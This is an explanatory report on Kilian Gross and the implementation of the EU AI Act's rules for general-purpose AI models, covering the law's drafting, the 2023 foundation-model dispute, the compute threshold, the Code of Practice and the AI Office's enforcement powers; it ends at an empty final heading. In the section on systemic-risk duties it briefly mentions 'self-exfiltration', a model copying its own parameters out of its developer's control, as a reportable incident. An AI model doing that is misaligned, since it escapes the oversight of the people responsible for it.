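# Kilian Gross on implementing the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI

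## Who is Kilian Gross, and how did the AI Act come to cover general-purpose models?

Kilian Gross is a German lawyer and European Commission official who led the unit that drafted the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. The Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Most of it concerns AI systems, meaning products or services that use AI, such as a tool for sorting job applications. A separate part concerns general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many products. The best-known examples are the models behind ChatGPT. The Commission's first draft contained no specific rules for such models, and in 2023 the argument over adding them nearly stopped the whole law from passing.

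Gross, whose name German sources often spell Groß, became head of the Commission's AI policy unit on 16 January 2020, according to ZEW's *CV of Kilian Gross*. The unit is part of DG CNECT, the Commission's department for digital policy. From 16 June 2024 he headed the unit for Regulation and Compliance in the Commission's new AI Office, which applies and enforces the Act's rules for general-purpose models. According to IAPP's conference biography, *Kilian Gross*, his staff there prepared guidance and secondary legislation and supported the drafting of codes of practice. He later also became the Office's deputy director. In November 2025 the Commission named him director for enabling and emerging technologies, a post outside the AI Office that covers supercomputing, quantum technology and chips.

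He had started at the Commission in its Legal Service and then spent five years in the energy department. From November 2015 he worked in the private office of Commissioner Günther Oettinger, mainly on anti-fraud policy and personnel.

Few people worked on the AI Act as continuously as Gross did, from the first draft to its application, so his public statements are useful for understanding the law. They are limited as evidence, though, because he was a civil servant speaking for an institution. Commissioners took the political decisions, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of the text. His unit's papers and slides are collective work, so a sentence in one of them does not establish what he personally thought.

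### From the White Paper to the proposal

The Commission was already working on AI policy when Gross arrived. *The EU approach to Artificial Intelligence* (Ivanova, 2022), a set of slides by a legal officer in his unit, traces this work from a European strategy in April 2018, through an expert group's guidelines for trustworthy AI in 2019, to the White Paper on AI of 19 February 2020. A white paper sets out policy options before the Commission proposes a law. The Commission published this one less than five weeks after Gross took up his post, so much of the preparation must have come before him, though his biographies rightly list it among the unit's work.

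In the White Paper, the Commission considered checks on AI applications before they could enter the European market, and requirements for data quality and traceability. *What’s Ahead for a Cooperative Regulatory Agenda on Artificial Intelligence?*, from the American think tank CSIS, described the approach as broad and "relatively intrusive". It also said the Commission had not substantiated its conviction that regulation would make Europe a leader in the data economy.

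A public consultation followed, and Gross discussed the replies with the European Parliament's Internal Market Committee on 3 September 2020. He said respondents worried most about fundamental rights and discrimination, and 28 percent wanted to ban remote biometric identification in public spaces (for example, cameras that recognise faces in a crowd). Marcel Kolaja, a Pirate Party member of the Parliament, asked whether the Commission might propose such a ban. Gross replied, "We will not exclude any option," according to Biometric Update's *European Commission hasn’t completely ruled out biometric facial recognition ban*. He added that the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already restricted facial recognition, and that the Commission would examine whether Europe needed further safeguards.

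The proposal of 21 April 2021 prohibited real-time biometric surveillance by law enforcement but allowed exceptions, such as the search for specific missing children, according to a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

### Four levels of risk

The proposal sorted AI systems by the danger of what people would use them for. It had four levels:

- Some uses were banned outright. An example is social scoring, in which authorities rate people by their behaviour.
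- High-risk systems could enter the market only if they met strict requirements. A hiring tool belongs here: its provider, the company that develops it and places it on the market, would have to assess whether it conformed to the law and meet standards for data quality.
- A third level carried duties of transparency. A chatbot must make clear to people that they are dealing with a machine.
- Everything else, such as a spam filter, faced no new obligations.

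The Commission expected the high-risk level to be small, and its impact assessment put it at no more than 5 to 15 percent of all AI applications. Gross made a similar point two weeks after publication, on 5 May 2021, at a panel of the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank. "About 80 to 85 percent of AI does not need significant regulation," he said, according to Mueller (2021) in *Event Recap*. His estimate is slightly different, since it leaves 15 to 20 percent for significant regulation. Both estimates count applications and don't indicate how many of them might one day run on the same few models.

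Mueller's account is the fullest record of how Gross defended the proposal in these years. Gross argued that AI has features existing law handles badly: its workings are opaque, its results are hard to predict, its decisions are hard to explain, and it depends on large amounts of data. He held that people should keep the same protection of their rights, and the same remedies, as in the analogue world. His economic argument for a single set of rules across all sectors was that separate national or industry rules would fragment the European market.

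On the same panel, Cornelia Kutterer of Microsoft questioned whether any dataset could be "error-free" and "complete", as the draft required for training data. Annika Linck of the European Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms, feared a repeat of the GDPR, which in her view had burdened small businesses and increased market concentration. Gross answered that the draft gave software developers streamlined requirements and clarified liability for those who deploy AI. He added that small firms would gain an advantage over competitors if they could certify their tools as trustworthy. That forecast was hopeful, since Linck's complaint was that such firms lacked the staff to absorb new rules. Gross conceded that the Commission did not want to give the impression that AI was too risky to pursue.

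His slides for the Parliament's special committee on AI on 30 September 2021, *Artificial intelligence, the EU data strategy and the Digital Compass* (Gross, 2021), shorten the same message to "Light but effective requirements". In *Artificial intelligence and data strategy, MEPs discuss international cooperation*, a report on that meeting, Mangin quoted the Commission as hoping that the EU could "ideally" set standards for international bodies to follow, but did not attribute the remark to Gross by name.

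### Why a model with many uses did not fit

A model is the trained component that turns an input into an output, and a system is the finished product around it. The 2021 proposal tied its duties to the system and the purpose its provider intended for it.

This works well when a company trains a program to rank job applications, because the company chose the data, knows the purpose and can test for it. But the developer of a large language model may have no particular use in mind, and the same model can end up in a hiring tool, a bank's chatbot and a spam filter, each at a different level of risk. If a small firm builds the hiring tool, it becomes the provider of a high-risk system and must answer for training data that it never saw and cannot change.

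The only help the draft offered such a firm was that suppliers of "pre-trained models" were to cooperate "as appropriate" with the providers of systems. According to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, a detailed analysis of the negotiations, the Commission had mostly narrow models in mind at the time. In September 2022, before ChatGPT drew wide attention to the problem, Engler and Renda (2022) objected that the proposal assumed a linear chain in which one entity places one system on the market, whereas real AI products are developed in many different configurations.

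Under EU procedure, the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, each adopt a position on a Commission proposal and then negotiate a common text. In the Council, the Slovenian presidency of 2021 at first explicitly excluded general-purpose AI from the Act. The French presidency of 2022 then extended some of the high-risk requirements to it. The position the Council adopted on 6 December 2022 kept this extension but left the Commission to settle the details later. It also let providers avoid the requirements by excluding high-risk uses in their terms of use.

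OpenAI had released ChatGPT six days earlier. On 7 December Gross spoke about the Act at a European Internet Forum (2022) event in Brussels, but the exchange with participants was under the Chatham House rule, which forbids attributing remarks to speakers. His known remarks from 2020 to 2022 do not deal with general-purpose models, and the record for the 2023 negotiations consists mainly of documents from his unit and the EU institutions.

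### The 2023 dispute over foundation models

The Parliament had not yet adopted its position, so it could still react. In March 2023 its two lead negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, proposed treating systems that write complex texts without human oversight as high-risk. Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat, objected that this "would make numerous activities high-risk that are not risky at all". Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that tracks lobbying, reports in *Byte by byte* (2023) that large technology companies had pushed hard to place responsibility for compliance on the "downstream deployers" who use their models.

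On 14 June 2023, the Parliament settled on a different solution, which was to regulate the models directly, then called foundation models. Their developers would have to work with independent experts to identify and reduce foreseeable harm to health, safety, basic rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. Developers of models that generate text or images would also have to publish summaries of the copyrighted material used in training. These duties would apply regardless of how a model was eventually used, so the Parliament's text departed much further from the 2021 design than the Council's did.

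By the autumn the Parliament and the Spanish presidency of the Council were working towards a tiered system with stricter rules only for the most powerful models. On 10 November, Germany, France and Italy rejected tighter regulation of foundation models, and the talks stalled (Bareis, 2023). The three governments wanted "mandatory self-regulation", in the words of their joint position (quoted in German AI Association, 2023). Developers would follow codes of conduct and publish model cards, short documents that describe a model and its limits.

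The best argument against binding duties on models was that harm depends on use, which was also the logic of the Commission's own proposal. A model that is harmless in a spam filter may be dangerous in a hiring tool, and the law already covered the hiring tool. Duties on the model itself would impose costs however it was used, and France and Germany feared the costs would cripple young European developers such as Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha.

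The case for binding rules was that model developers are better able to prevent harm than the companies that build on their models. *Protect the EU AI Act*, by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, argued that developers' choices about data and design affect every product built on a model. If the training data contain a bias, the maker of a hiring tool can do little to remove it. A single flaw can spread into thousands of products, and small firms would bear the burden of defects they did not cause. The institute also doubted that companies would stick to voluntary codes, noting that the Commission had been unable to stop X, formerly Twitter, from leaving the EU's code on disinformation.

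The institute overstated its case when it said that the three governments wanted to exempt foundation models "from regulation entirely", since the models would still have faced the rules for systems once a company used them for a high-risk purpose. But it had the better argument on the central point. Regulating uses is enough only if the provider of the product can find and correct the fault, and with large models the provider often cannot. The governments' concern about cost was a reason to keep the duties light for smaller developers, but less obviously a reason to have no binding duties at all.

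The compromise went roughly that way. In November the Commission put forward a text that kept the tiers but weakened the rules overall, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023). Negotiators reached agreement on 8 December 2023. Every provider of a general-purpose model would have to document it and give information to the companies that build on it. Providers of models with systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause across the EU, would also have to test them and reduce their risks. The amount of computation used in training would be a first indication of which models these were. The Parliament got obligations in law, while the three governments got a light regime for most models and codes of practice that providers could use to show compliance with the law, but not to replace it. Within hours of the deal, Carme Artigas, who negotiated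 for Spain, said that Mistral would probably not have to meet the new controls for the time being because it was still in its research and development phase, Fortune (2023) reported.

*Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* concludes that the agreement kept the idea of regulating by risk and added a new category of risk to the existing ones. Genna (2024), in *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act*, found the definition of systemic risk close to circular, because it refers to a risk specific to models with "high-impact capabilities", and these are the capabilities of the most advanced models. In his view, this vagueness left the Commission with wide discretion to decide which companies would face the heavier rules. The four risk levels for AI systems remained as the Commission had designed them, while the rules for models formed what CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank,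 calls a parallel regime, in which a model's capability counts for more than any particular use.

Some governments remained dissatisfied and considered reopening the talks, but the member states' ambassadors approved the text on 2 February 2024. The Parliament approved it on 13 March and the Council on 21 May, and the Act appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July.

### The original timetable

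The Act as published took effect in stages over three years. The bans applied first. The rules for general-purpose models followed a year after the Act entered into force, well before most rules for high-risk systems, which had been the core of the 2021 proposal. In November 2025 the Commission proposed changing some of the later dates.

| Date | What was to apply |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | Entry into force |
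| 2 February 2025 | Bans on prohibited uses; duty of companies to give staff a basic understanding of AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose AI models; deadline for member states to name their authorities |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including those for high-risk uses such as hiring; the Commission's powers to enforce the rules for models |
| 2 August 2027 | Rules for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices; deadline for general-purpose models already on the market before 2 August 2025 |

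## What must developers of general-purpose models do, and how were the details settled?

The 2023 compromise gave every provider of a general-purpose model a basic set of duties and added heavier ones for models with systemic risk. The articles that contain these duties are short and leave open practical questions, such as how to count the computation that went into a model or who is responsible once another company has altered it. Three documents published in July 2025 dealt with most of these questions: a Code of Practice by independent experts, and guidelines and a reporting template by the Commission. The duties began to apply only weeks later, on 2 August 2025.

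### The duties of every provider

Every provider has four main duties, according to the text of the Act on the European Commission's *Article 53* page:

- It must write technical documentation of the model, covering how it trained and tested the model and what the evaluations found, and give this to the AI Office on request.
- It must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do, and to meet their own duties under the Act.
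- It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. Rightsholders can reserve their works against automated copying for data analysis, and the provider must detect and respect such reservations.
- It must publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content it used for training.

A provider from outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the Union.

The duty to inform other companies partly helps the small firm with a hiring tool. The firm is still responsible for its product, but the model's developer must now tell it what type of data went into the model, where the data came from and how the developer selected them, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The firm does not gain a right to have the data corrected.

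Providers of open-source models are exempt from both documentation duties and do not need an EU representative, because anyone can inspect such a model. They must still have a copyright policy and publish the summary, since a model's parameters (the numbers it learned in training) reveal little about the training data. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

The European Commission interprets "open source" strictly. Its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) exclude licences that permit only research, or that require a separate agreement once a product passes a certain number of users. Meta's Llama licences have contained such a user limit. A provider also loses the exemption if it charges for access to the model, or if it requires users to provide personal data for any purpose other than security.

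### Models with systemic risk

Article 55 adds four duties for providers of these models. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model behave dangerously, for example by asking it for help with a weapon. Providers must also assess and reduce systemic risks from the model's development, release or use. They must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and they must protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

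The Commission interprets these duties broadly. In its view, the duty to assess risk starts with the main training run, well before anyone can use the model. Reportable incidents include the theft of a model's parameters and "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies its own parameters out of the developer's control.

The law presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, as the European Commission's *Article 51* page shows. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication. For ordinary large language models the Commission accepts a simple estimate:

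training computation ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. The factor of six arises because, for each token, every parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction and about four more when the training program works out how to correct the model.

For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens of text, the formula gives 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the threshold. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on the same amount of text comes to 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than three times the threshold. With this much text, a model reaches the threshold at about 111 billion parameters.

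The Commission allows an error of 30 percent in such estimates, which would not change the result for either model. The rules on what to count can matter more. Providers must include the computation they use to generate private training data, even data they later discard. Suppose the developer of the smaller model used the larger one to generate 5 trillion tokens of training text. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so this would add 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and put the smaller model just over the threshold. The computation used to train the larger model would not count.

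A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold. This can happen before training begins, because companies allocate computing power in advance. The provider may argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, but it bears the burden of proof. The heavier duties apply while the Commission considers the case. The Commission will not accept that the provider's own safeguards have made the model safe, because reducing the risk is one of the heavier duties.

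### Is computation a good measure of risk?

The main objection to the threshold is that computation is a poor proxy for danger. As methods improve, developers need less computation to reach the same level of ability. A small model can learn a great deal from a large model's answers, and much of the computation behind those answers is not counted. Some models also become more capable by computing for longer when they answer a question, which a measure of training computation cannot capture. Conversely, a large and expensive model may turn out to be mediocre.

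The Commission concedes part of this. In the guidelines it calls training computation "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", although it was writing there about a lower figure, 10²³ FLOP, which it uses to decide whether a model is general-purpose. Its reasons for using computation anyway apply to both figures. Computation combines the size of a model and the amount of training data in one number. Companies can estimate that number fairly easily, and they can do so before the model exists and its abilities can be tested.

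That is a convincing defence of the threshold as a first filter, and the Act treats it as one. Providers can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. But unless the Commission uses that power, a small and very capable model will escape the heavier duties.

The Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, but it is still 10²⁵ in the version consolidated to 27 July 2026, which includes that year's amendments. The legal definition behind the threshold refers to the most advanced models of the day. As those models improve, a model slightly above 10²⁵ is less likely to be among them, and its provider has a better chance of rebutting the presumption. Keeping the figure fixed is cautious, but it probably puts a growing number of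 companies through a procedure designed for the few with the most advanced models.

### Who counts as a provider?

The Commission published the guidelines on 18 July 2025. They do not bind companies or courts, but the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them.

As a rule of thumb, the Commission treats a model as general-purpose if training took more than 10²³ FLOP and the model can generate language, or images or video from text. It raised the threshold to this level after a public consultation because it decided that some of the small models behind its first proposal were unrepresentative. Academic groups and non-profits had trained them purely for research. A model's abilities still matter more than its training compute, so a model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, even if training took ten times as much.

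The provider is whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. This holds even if the model is free or the provider is outside the EU. If an American developer clearly excludes the EU market and a European company builds the model into a product there anyway, the European company becomes the provider.

Most European businesses adapt existing models, so the rule for modification affects many more companies than the rule for developers. The Commission decided that a company becomes the provider of a modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For the model with 70 billion parameters, the threshold is 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, enough to train it on another 5 trillion tokens. Training it on a billion tokens of company documents would take one five-thousandth of that. Businesses that make small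 modifications "should not be unduly burdened", a Commission spokesperson said, according to the technology site The Stack.

A company that crosses the line has to document only its own changes and the data it added. But if the original model has systemic risk, the company also takes on the heavier duties.

The Commission acknowledges that few modifications are currently this large. The rule is convenient for business, but it doesn't fully match the principle behind it, which is that a company should become a provider if it significantly changes a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Even a little extra training can be enough to remove a model's safeguards. The one-third figure is only "indicative" in the guidelines, so the Commission has room to act in such a case. Its *General FAQ* presents the figure more definitively, as the point at which a modifier becomes a provider.

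### The Code of Practice

The Code sets out measures that providers can take to meet their duties. Thirteen independent experts wrote it with input from more than 1,000 participants, including developers, academics, rightsholders and civil society groups, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The AI Office organised the process, in which the experts led four working groups and went through three drafts. They invited comments on the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) until 30 March.

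The final version has three chapters. The one on transparency contains a standard form for documenting a model, and the one on copyright describes what a copyright policy should include. The chapter on safety and security is much more demanding and applies only to models with systemic risk. One of its commitments requires a provider to decide who in the company oversees risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors its management, and who provides assurance that the arrangements work. More than a year later, companies still needed help interpreting this commitment, which is the sole subject of the European Commission's report *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published on 28 October 2026.

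Developers can choose whether to sign the Code, but they must meet the duties either way. For signatories, the Commission focuses on whether they follow the Code, and it may take their commitments into account when setting a fine. Companies that don't sign must show by other means that they comply. The Commission suggests that they compare their own measures with the Code's and explain the gaps, and warns that they may receive more requests for information. The Code is meant to serve only until harmonised standards exist. Only those standards will give companies a formal presumption that they comply.

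### What Gross said about the delay

The experts missed the Code's due date of 2 May 2025. At Politico's AI and Tech Summit on 13 May, Gross confirmed that the Code would arrive within weeks and said the AI Office would release it well before the August deadline, according to Politico's *EU Commission opens door for ‘targeted changes’ to AI Act* (2025). Both statements are the reporter's paraphrases, and the article's direct quotations concern possible amendments to the Act. The article also mentions heavy lobbying by the US government, but does not attribute that point to Gross.

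The day before, Lucilla Sioli, the head of the AI Office, had said more precisely that the Code would come in July. Newman (2025), in *AI model providers to see EU code of practice in July*, attributed the delay to efforts to align the Code with the guidelines and to win the support of major AI companies while the US government applied pressure.

The Code appeared on 10 July, 58 days after Gross spoke and 23 days before the duties began. He was right that it would come before August, but "well before" overstated the margin. The guidelines, which companies needed to judge whether the rules covered them, came eight days after the Code. The Commission formally confirmed the Code as a way to show compliance only on 1 August, the day before the deadline. It partly made up for these delays by promising that, during the first year, it would treat signatories that had not yet implemented every commitment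 as acting in good faith.

Gross has no known public remarks on the FLOP threshold, the guidelines or the training-data template.

### Who signed, and who objected

Kroet (2025), writing for Euronews, counted 26 companies among the first signatories, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and IBM. By September 2026, the list on the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page had 21 names, including OpenAI, Anthropic and the European developers Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha. Elon Musk's xAI is listed separately because it signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to show by other means that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign, and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list either.

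Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The Code's stated purpose, in a passage quoted by the law firm Paul Weiss, is to help providers meet existing obligations "without creating new ones". This is legally correct, because a company may ignore the Code and comply in another way. In practice, Kaplan had a point about the Code going beyond the Act, since the Commission wants companies that reject the Code to explain how their approach compares with it.

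Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that the US administration went further and accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. That accusation is too strong. The Commission made signing attractive and refusal inconvenient, but Meta still refused, and xAI signed only the one chapter it wanted.

Civil society groups had the opposite complaint, that the large developers had too much influence. In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl criticised the drafting process for giving model developers their own workshops with the experts and other participants far less access. The Commission has stressed the number and variety of participants, but this does not really answer the criticism, because a thousand participants can have very unequal chances of being heard. On the other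 hand, the developers would have to carry out the measures, so the experts had good reason to question them closely about what was feasible.

### The summary of training data

The Commission published its template for the public summary on 24 July 2025. Providers use it to describe their training data by type of source, such as public datasets, licensed collections, websites, user data and text generated by other models. For material collected from the web, they must list the top 10 percent of domains by amount of content, with a lighter rule for small companies.

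A coalition of European authors, publishers, musicians and other rightsholders objected within days that the template, the Code and the guidelines together failed to protect their work. A novelist may learn from a summary that a developer copied a certain website, but not whether her own book was in the data. The Commission argues that the Act requires only a summary, which under the Act's preamble should be broad in scope rather than technically detailed, with due regard for trade secrets. The Commission is right about the wording of the law, and the rightsholders' quarrel is with the compromise that the Parliament and the governments reached.

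The guidelines gave them another reason to be disappointed. Providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 do not have to retrain those models, or make them "unlearn" particular works, where this is impossible or information about the data is missing. Providers must disclose and justify such gaps in the copyright policy and the summary. But the guidelines interpret only the AI Act, so an author whose work is in an older model can still sue under copyright law.

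## Who enforces the rules, and with what powers?

The European Commission enforces the rules for general-purpose models through its AI Office, while national authorities enforce the rules for most AI systems. Gross explained this arrangement twice in 2024, after the European Parliament had approved the Act but before it became law. He spoke on 24 April at a debate in Brussels held by ZEW, a German economic research institute, and on 15 May before the digital affairs committee of the Bundestag, the German parliament. The Commission's powers to investigate and fine model providers began on 2 August 2026.

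### Who should test the most capable models?

The Act requires adversarial testing of models with systemic risk, but it does not specify whether outsiders should do the testing or when a provider has done enough. ZEW's *Artificial Intelligence Needs to Be Secure* (2024) paraphrases Gross's remarks to an audience. He said that the Act was abstract but the Commission had clear ideas about how to apply it. He said the AI Office would be able to order adversarial tests and assess them, and might ask for direct access to a model to check its safety. He added that civil society and other interested groups should be able to take part.

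Dominik Rehse, an economist at ZEW, presented a more specific plan he had developed with two colleagues. Developers have a conflict of interest when they test their own models, so independent bodies should run the tests. Codes and standards should set goals, so that it is clear when a model has passed. Testers would earn a reward for each fault they found, separate validators would judge whether the fault was real, and the developer would pay for everything.

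The payment rule is the most original part of the plan. Suppose the developer pays €1,000 for each confirmed fault. Testing a model with 500 faults would cost €500,000, but only €100,000 if the developer removed 400 of them beforehand. The developer therefore has a reason to make the model safer before the testers see it. Without the validators, testers could earn money by reporting trivial faults. A flat price would still be too crude, since one answer that helps someone build a weapon matters more than hundreds of rude ones.

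Olga Nowicka of OpenAI replied that her company already used a network of outside experts, and that evaluating GPT-4 alone had taken six months. OpenAI wanted to test internally early on so it could correct errors quickly. She asked for flexibility in applying the Act and for protection of company secrets. Early internal tests are compatible with Rehse's plan, because outsiders could still test the finished model. Secrecy is a smaller obstacle than it may seem, since testers can learn a great deal just by questioning a model. The direct access that Gross mentioned could reveal more, and a company would then have to trust the AI Office to keep what it saw confidential.

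### Two levels of enforcement

Two documents record the Bundestag hearing. The European Commission's *Stellungnahme der Europäischen Kommission zum Fragenkatalog* (2024) answers 18 written questions from the committee. The Bundestag filed it under Gross's name, but it states the Commission's position. Gross's own words are in the verbatim record, the Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 63. Sitzung* (2024).

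In the written statement, the Commission described this division as a "dualistic" system with two separate regimes. The AI Office cannot give national authorities instructions. In exceptional cases the Commission can review a national measure, for example under the Act's safeguard procedure. The AI Office may prepare such a decision, but the Commission has to take it.

In the earlier example of a small firm that builds a hiring tool on another company's model, the AI Office is responsible if the developer has not documented the model properly. If the tool treats applicants unfairly, a national authority has to act, even though the cause may lie in the model. The AI Office and the national authorities therefore need each other's information. They coordinate mainly through the AI Board, which consists of representatives of the member states.

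Gross described the same division to the committee and asked governments to send representatives to the Board at once, even provisionally, instead of using the year the Act allowed them. He also stressed that national authorities would need enough staff and expertise. By March 2026, only eight member states had told the Commission who their central contact point was, though the deadline was August 2025, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

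Governments can choose between one authority and several. Spain created a single agency for AI, while Denmark gave its digital agency a coordinating role among several authorities. By default, the bodies that already supervise products such as medical devices also supervise the AI in them, and financial regulators supervise the AI that banks use. The data protection authority, or one with similar independence, must supervise AI used by police, border control and the courts.

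Coordination is a particular problem in Germany. Patrick Glauner, a professor of AI who spoke at the hearing, estimated that the country had 200 or 300 market surveillance authorities. Nicole Büttner-Thiel of the German Startups Association asked what a company should do if two or three of them disagreed. The Commission replied in writing that member states should avoid overlapping responsibilities, but left them to decide how.

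By August 2026 the division was less clear-cut than the statement had suggested. The AI Office now enforces the bans and transparency rules for systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). It also enforces them for systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. The AI Office supervises ChatGPT because OpenAI makes both the model and the chatbot. A national authority normally supervises a similar chatbot built on another company's model. The largest providers avoid 27 parallel investigations, but two competing products can have different supervisors.

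### What member states can decide

The Act applies directly in every member state, so parliaments do not have to turn it into national law. Gross told the Bundestag committee that national parliaments can add rules about how people use AI, but not about the product itself, because a product that is legal in one member state must be legal in all of them. For example, Germany could restrict how employers use hiring software, but it could not require an extra safety test before the software goes on sale.

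The Commission's written answers leave less room for national rules in one case. AlgorithmWatch, a German civil society group, wanted a public register of all AI systems that public authorities use. The Commission advised against any registration duty beyond the EU's own database of high-risk systems, even though such a register appears to be a rule about use. It wrote that the Act fully harmonises obligations for both sale and use. It did not say that an additional registration duty would be illegal, so the law remained unclear.

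The final Act kept the proposal's ban on real-time biometric identification by police in public spaces. The limited exceptions apply only in a country that passes a law to permit them. That law must set safeguards and require approval from a court or an independent authority.

The Act treats searching recorded footage as a high-risk use but does not ban it. Police need authorisation unless they are identifying a suspect for the first time, and they may not base a decision that harms someone on the software's result alone. Member states can pass stricter laws.

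The Commission gave two reasons for treating real-time identification more strictly than later searches. Data protection law already covered most later searches, and real-time identification is more intrusive because its effects are immediate and leave little time to correct a mistake. Kilian Vieth-Ditlmann of AlgorithmWatch told the committee that the distinction made no sense. The Act does not define how much later a search must be to count as a later one, and recordings allow police to build profiles of people's behaviour. The Commission is right that a false match is more dangerous when officers can act on it within seconds. But recordings may well be the greater surveillance threat to people who are not suspects, and the Act leaves that problem to national parliaments.

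Providers must make AI-generated content detectable, for example with a watermark. Those who publish deepfakes, or AI-written texts that inform the public on matters of public interest, must label them. Member states can decide how their authorities handle complaints and investigations, but they cannot change these duties. The rules took effect on 2 August 2026, though providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December to add machine-readable marks.

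In 2024 the Commission expected labels to help against disinformation by showing where content came from. Critics doubt that this is enough. In *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank Interface said that chatbots can persuade even people who know they are talking to a machine. Obvious satire is exempt from the full labelling rules, but Joe McNamee of EU DisinfoLab pointed out that it may no longer be obvious once someone reposts it elsewhere. Labels are useful for showing the origin of content, but they do not show whether it is true.

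**Regulatory sandboxes.** In a sandbox, a company develops and tests a new AI system under an authority's supervision, for a limited time and following an agreed plan. Every member state must set up at least one. National authorities run them, and the Commission sets common minimum principles. A company can also test a high-risk system in real conditions outside a sandbox if the authority approves its plan first. The safeguards for these tests are the same across the EU.

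Glauner warned the committee not to expect too much from sandboxes, because they do not lower the Act's requirements, although the authority may refrain from imposing fines. Büttner-Thiel was more hopeful. She wanted separate staff for advice and for inspections, since a start-up will not speak openly to people who are looking for its mistakes. Germany could do this on its own, because each member state decides how to organise its sandboxes.

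### The powers over model providers

The Commission's powers over the providers of general-purpose models increase in severity:

1. **Information requests.** Under Article 91 it can demand documents and answers from a provider. It also reserves the right to interview a company's staff, according to McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*.
2. **Evaluations.** Under Article 92 it can examine a model itself and require the provider to give it access.
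3. **Corrective measures.** Under Article 93 it can require a provider to put a problem right.
4. **Withdrawal.** If that is not enough, it can restrict a model's availability or have the provider take it off the EU market.
5. **Fines.** Under Article 101 it can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission can sometimes impose a fine without going through every step first. For example, a provider risks a fine just for giving a misleading answer to an information request (TIC's en la Web, *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act*, 2026).

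The maximum fine is €15 million for companies with a turnover of up to €500 million and 3% of turnover for larger ones, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million. Losing the European market would probably be worse for a company of that size. But withdrawing a model from the market would also hurt every European business that had built a product on it, which gives the Commission a reason to use this power rarely.

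Gross's April 2024 description matches these powers well. The Parliament had already approved the text, so he didn't have to predict what the law would say. He was slightly imprecise about ordering adversarial tests, because the Act itself imposes the duty to test and the Commission can only enforce it.

### Does the AI Office have enough people?

At the hearing, the Social Democrat Armand Zorn asked Gross how far the AI Office had got and mentioned rumours that France had already secured certain posts. Gross did not respond to the rumours. He said the Office would have about 100 people and that all the new staff would be in place by the end of 2025.

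The Office has grown beyond that. In July 2026 a Commission official told Soares that it had 145 staff in six teams. In the same article, Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk, said that only about 35 people worked on enforcement. The two figures are compatible because the 145 includes teams with other tasks. The regulation and compliance team, which Gross used to head, had 34 people and the AI safety team had 38, so Touzet's figure is close to the size of either one. Enforcement requires both lawyers and people who can test models, so the two teams' combined staff of 72, about half the Office, is probably a fairer measure.

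The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for enforcement. McNeil wrote for the Associated Press that the EU was already rolling them out as a new team, but according to Soares, the posts still depended on the EU's 2027 budget.

Even 72 people is not many for this work. The Office has sent questions to more than 30 providers, and OpenAI needed six months to evaluate one of its own models. Touzet therefore wanted the Office to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. That seems sensible for the rules on systemic risk, but it would do little to help an author complaining about a smaller developer's training data.

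A scientific panel of 60 independent specialists advises the AI Office and national authorities, and Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, has become the Office's lead scientific adviser. In May 2024, Gross named setting up the panel as one of the first tasks, but it first met only shortly before the enforcement powers began.

The formal channel for civil society was also slow to open. At the hearing, the committee's chair, Tabea Rößner, asked Gross whether Germany should have its own advisory council on AI. He left that to the member states, but pointed out that the EU's structure already included an Advisory Forum that would give civil society a voice. The Forum held its second meeting on 16 November 2026, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

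### Enforcement since August 2026

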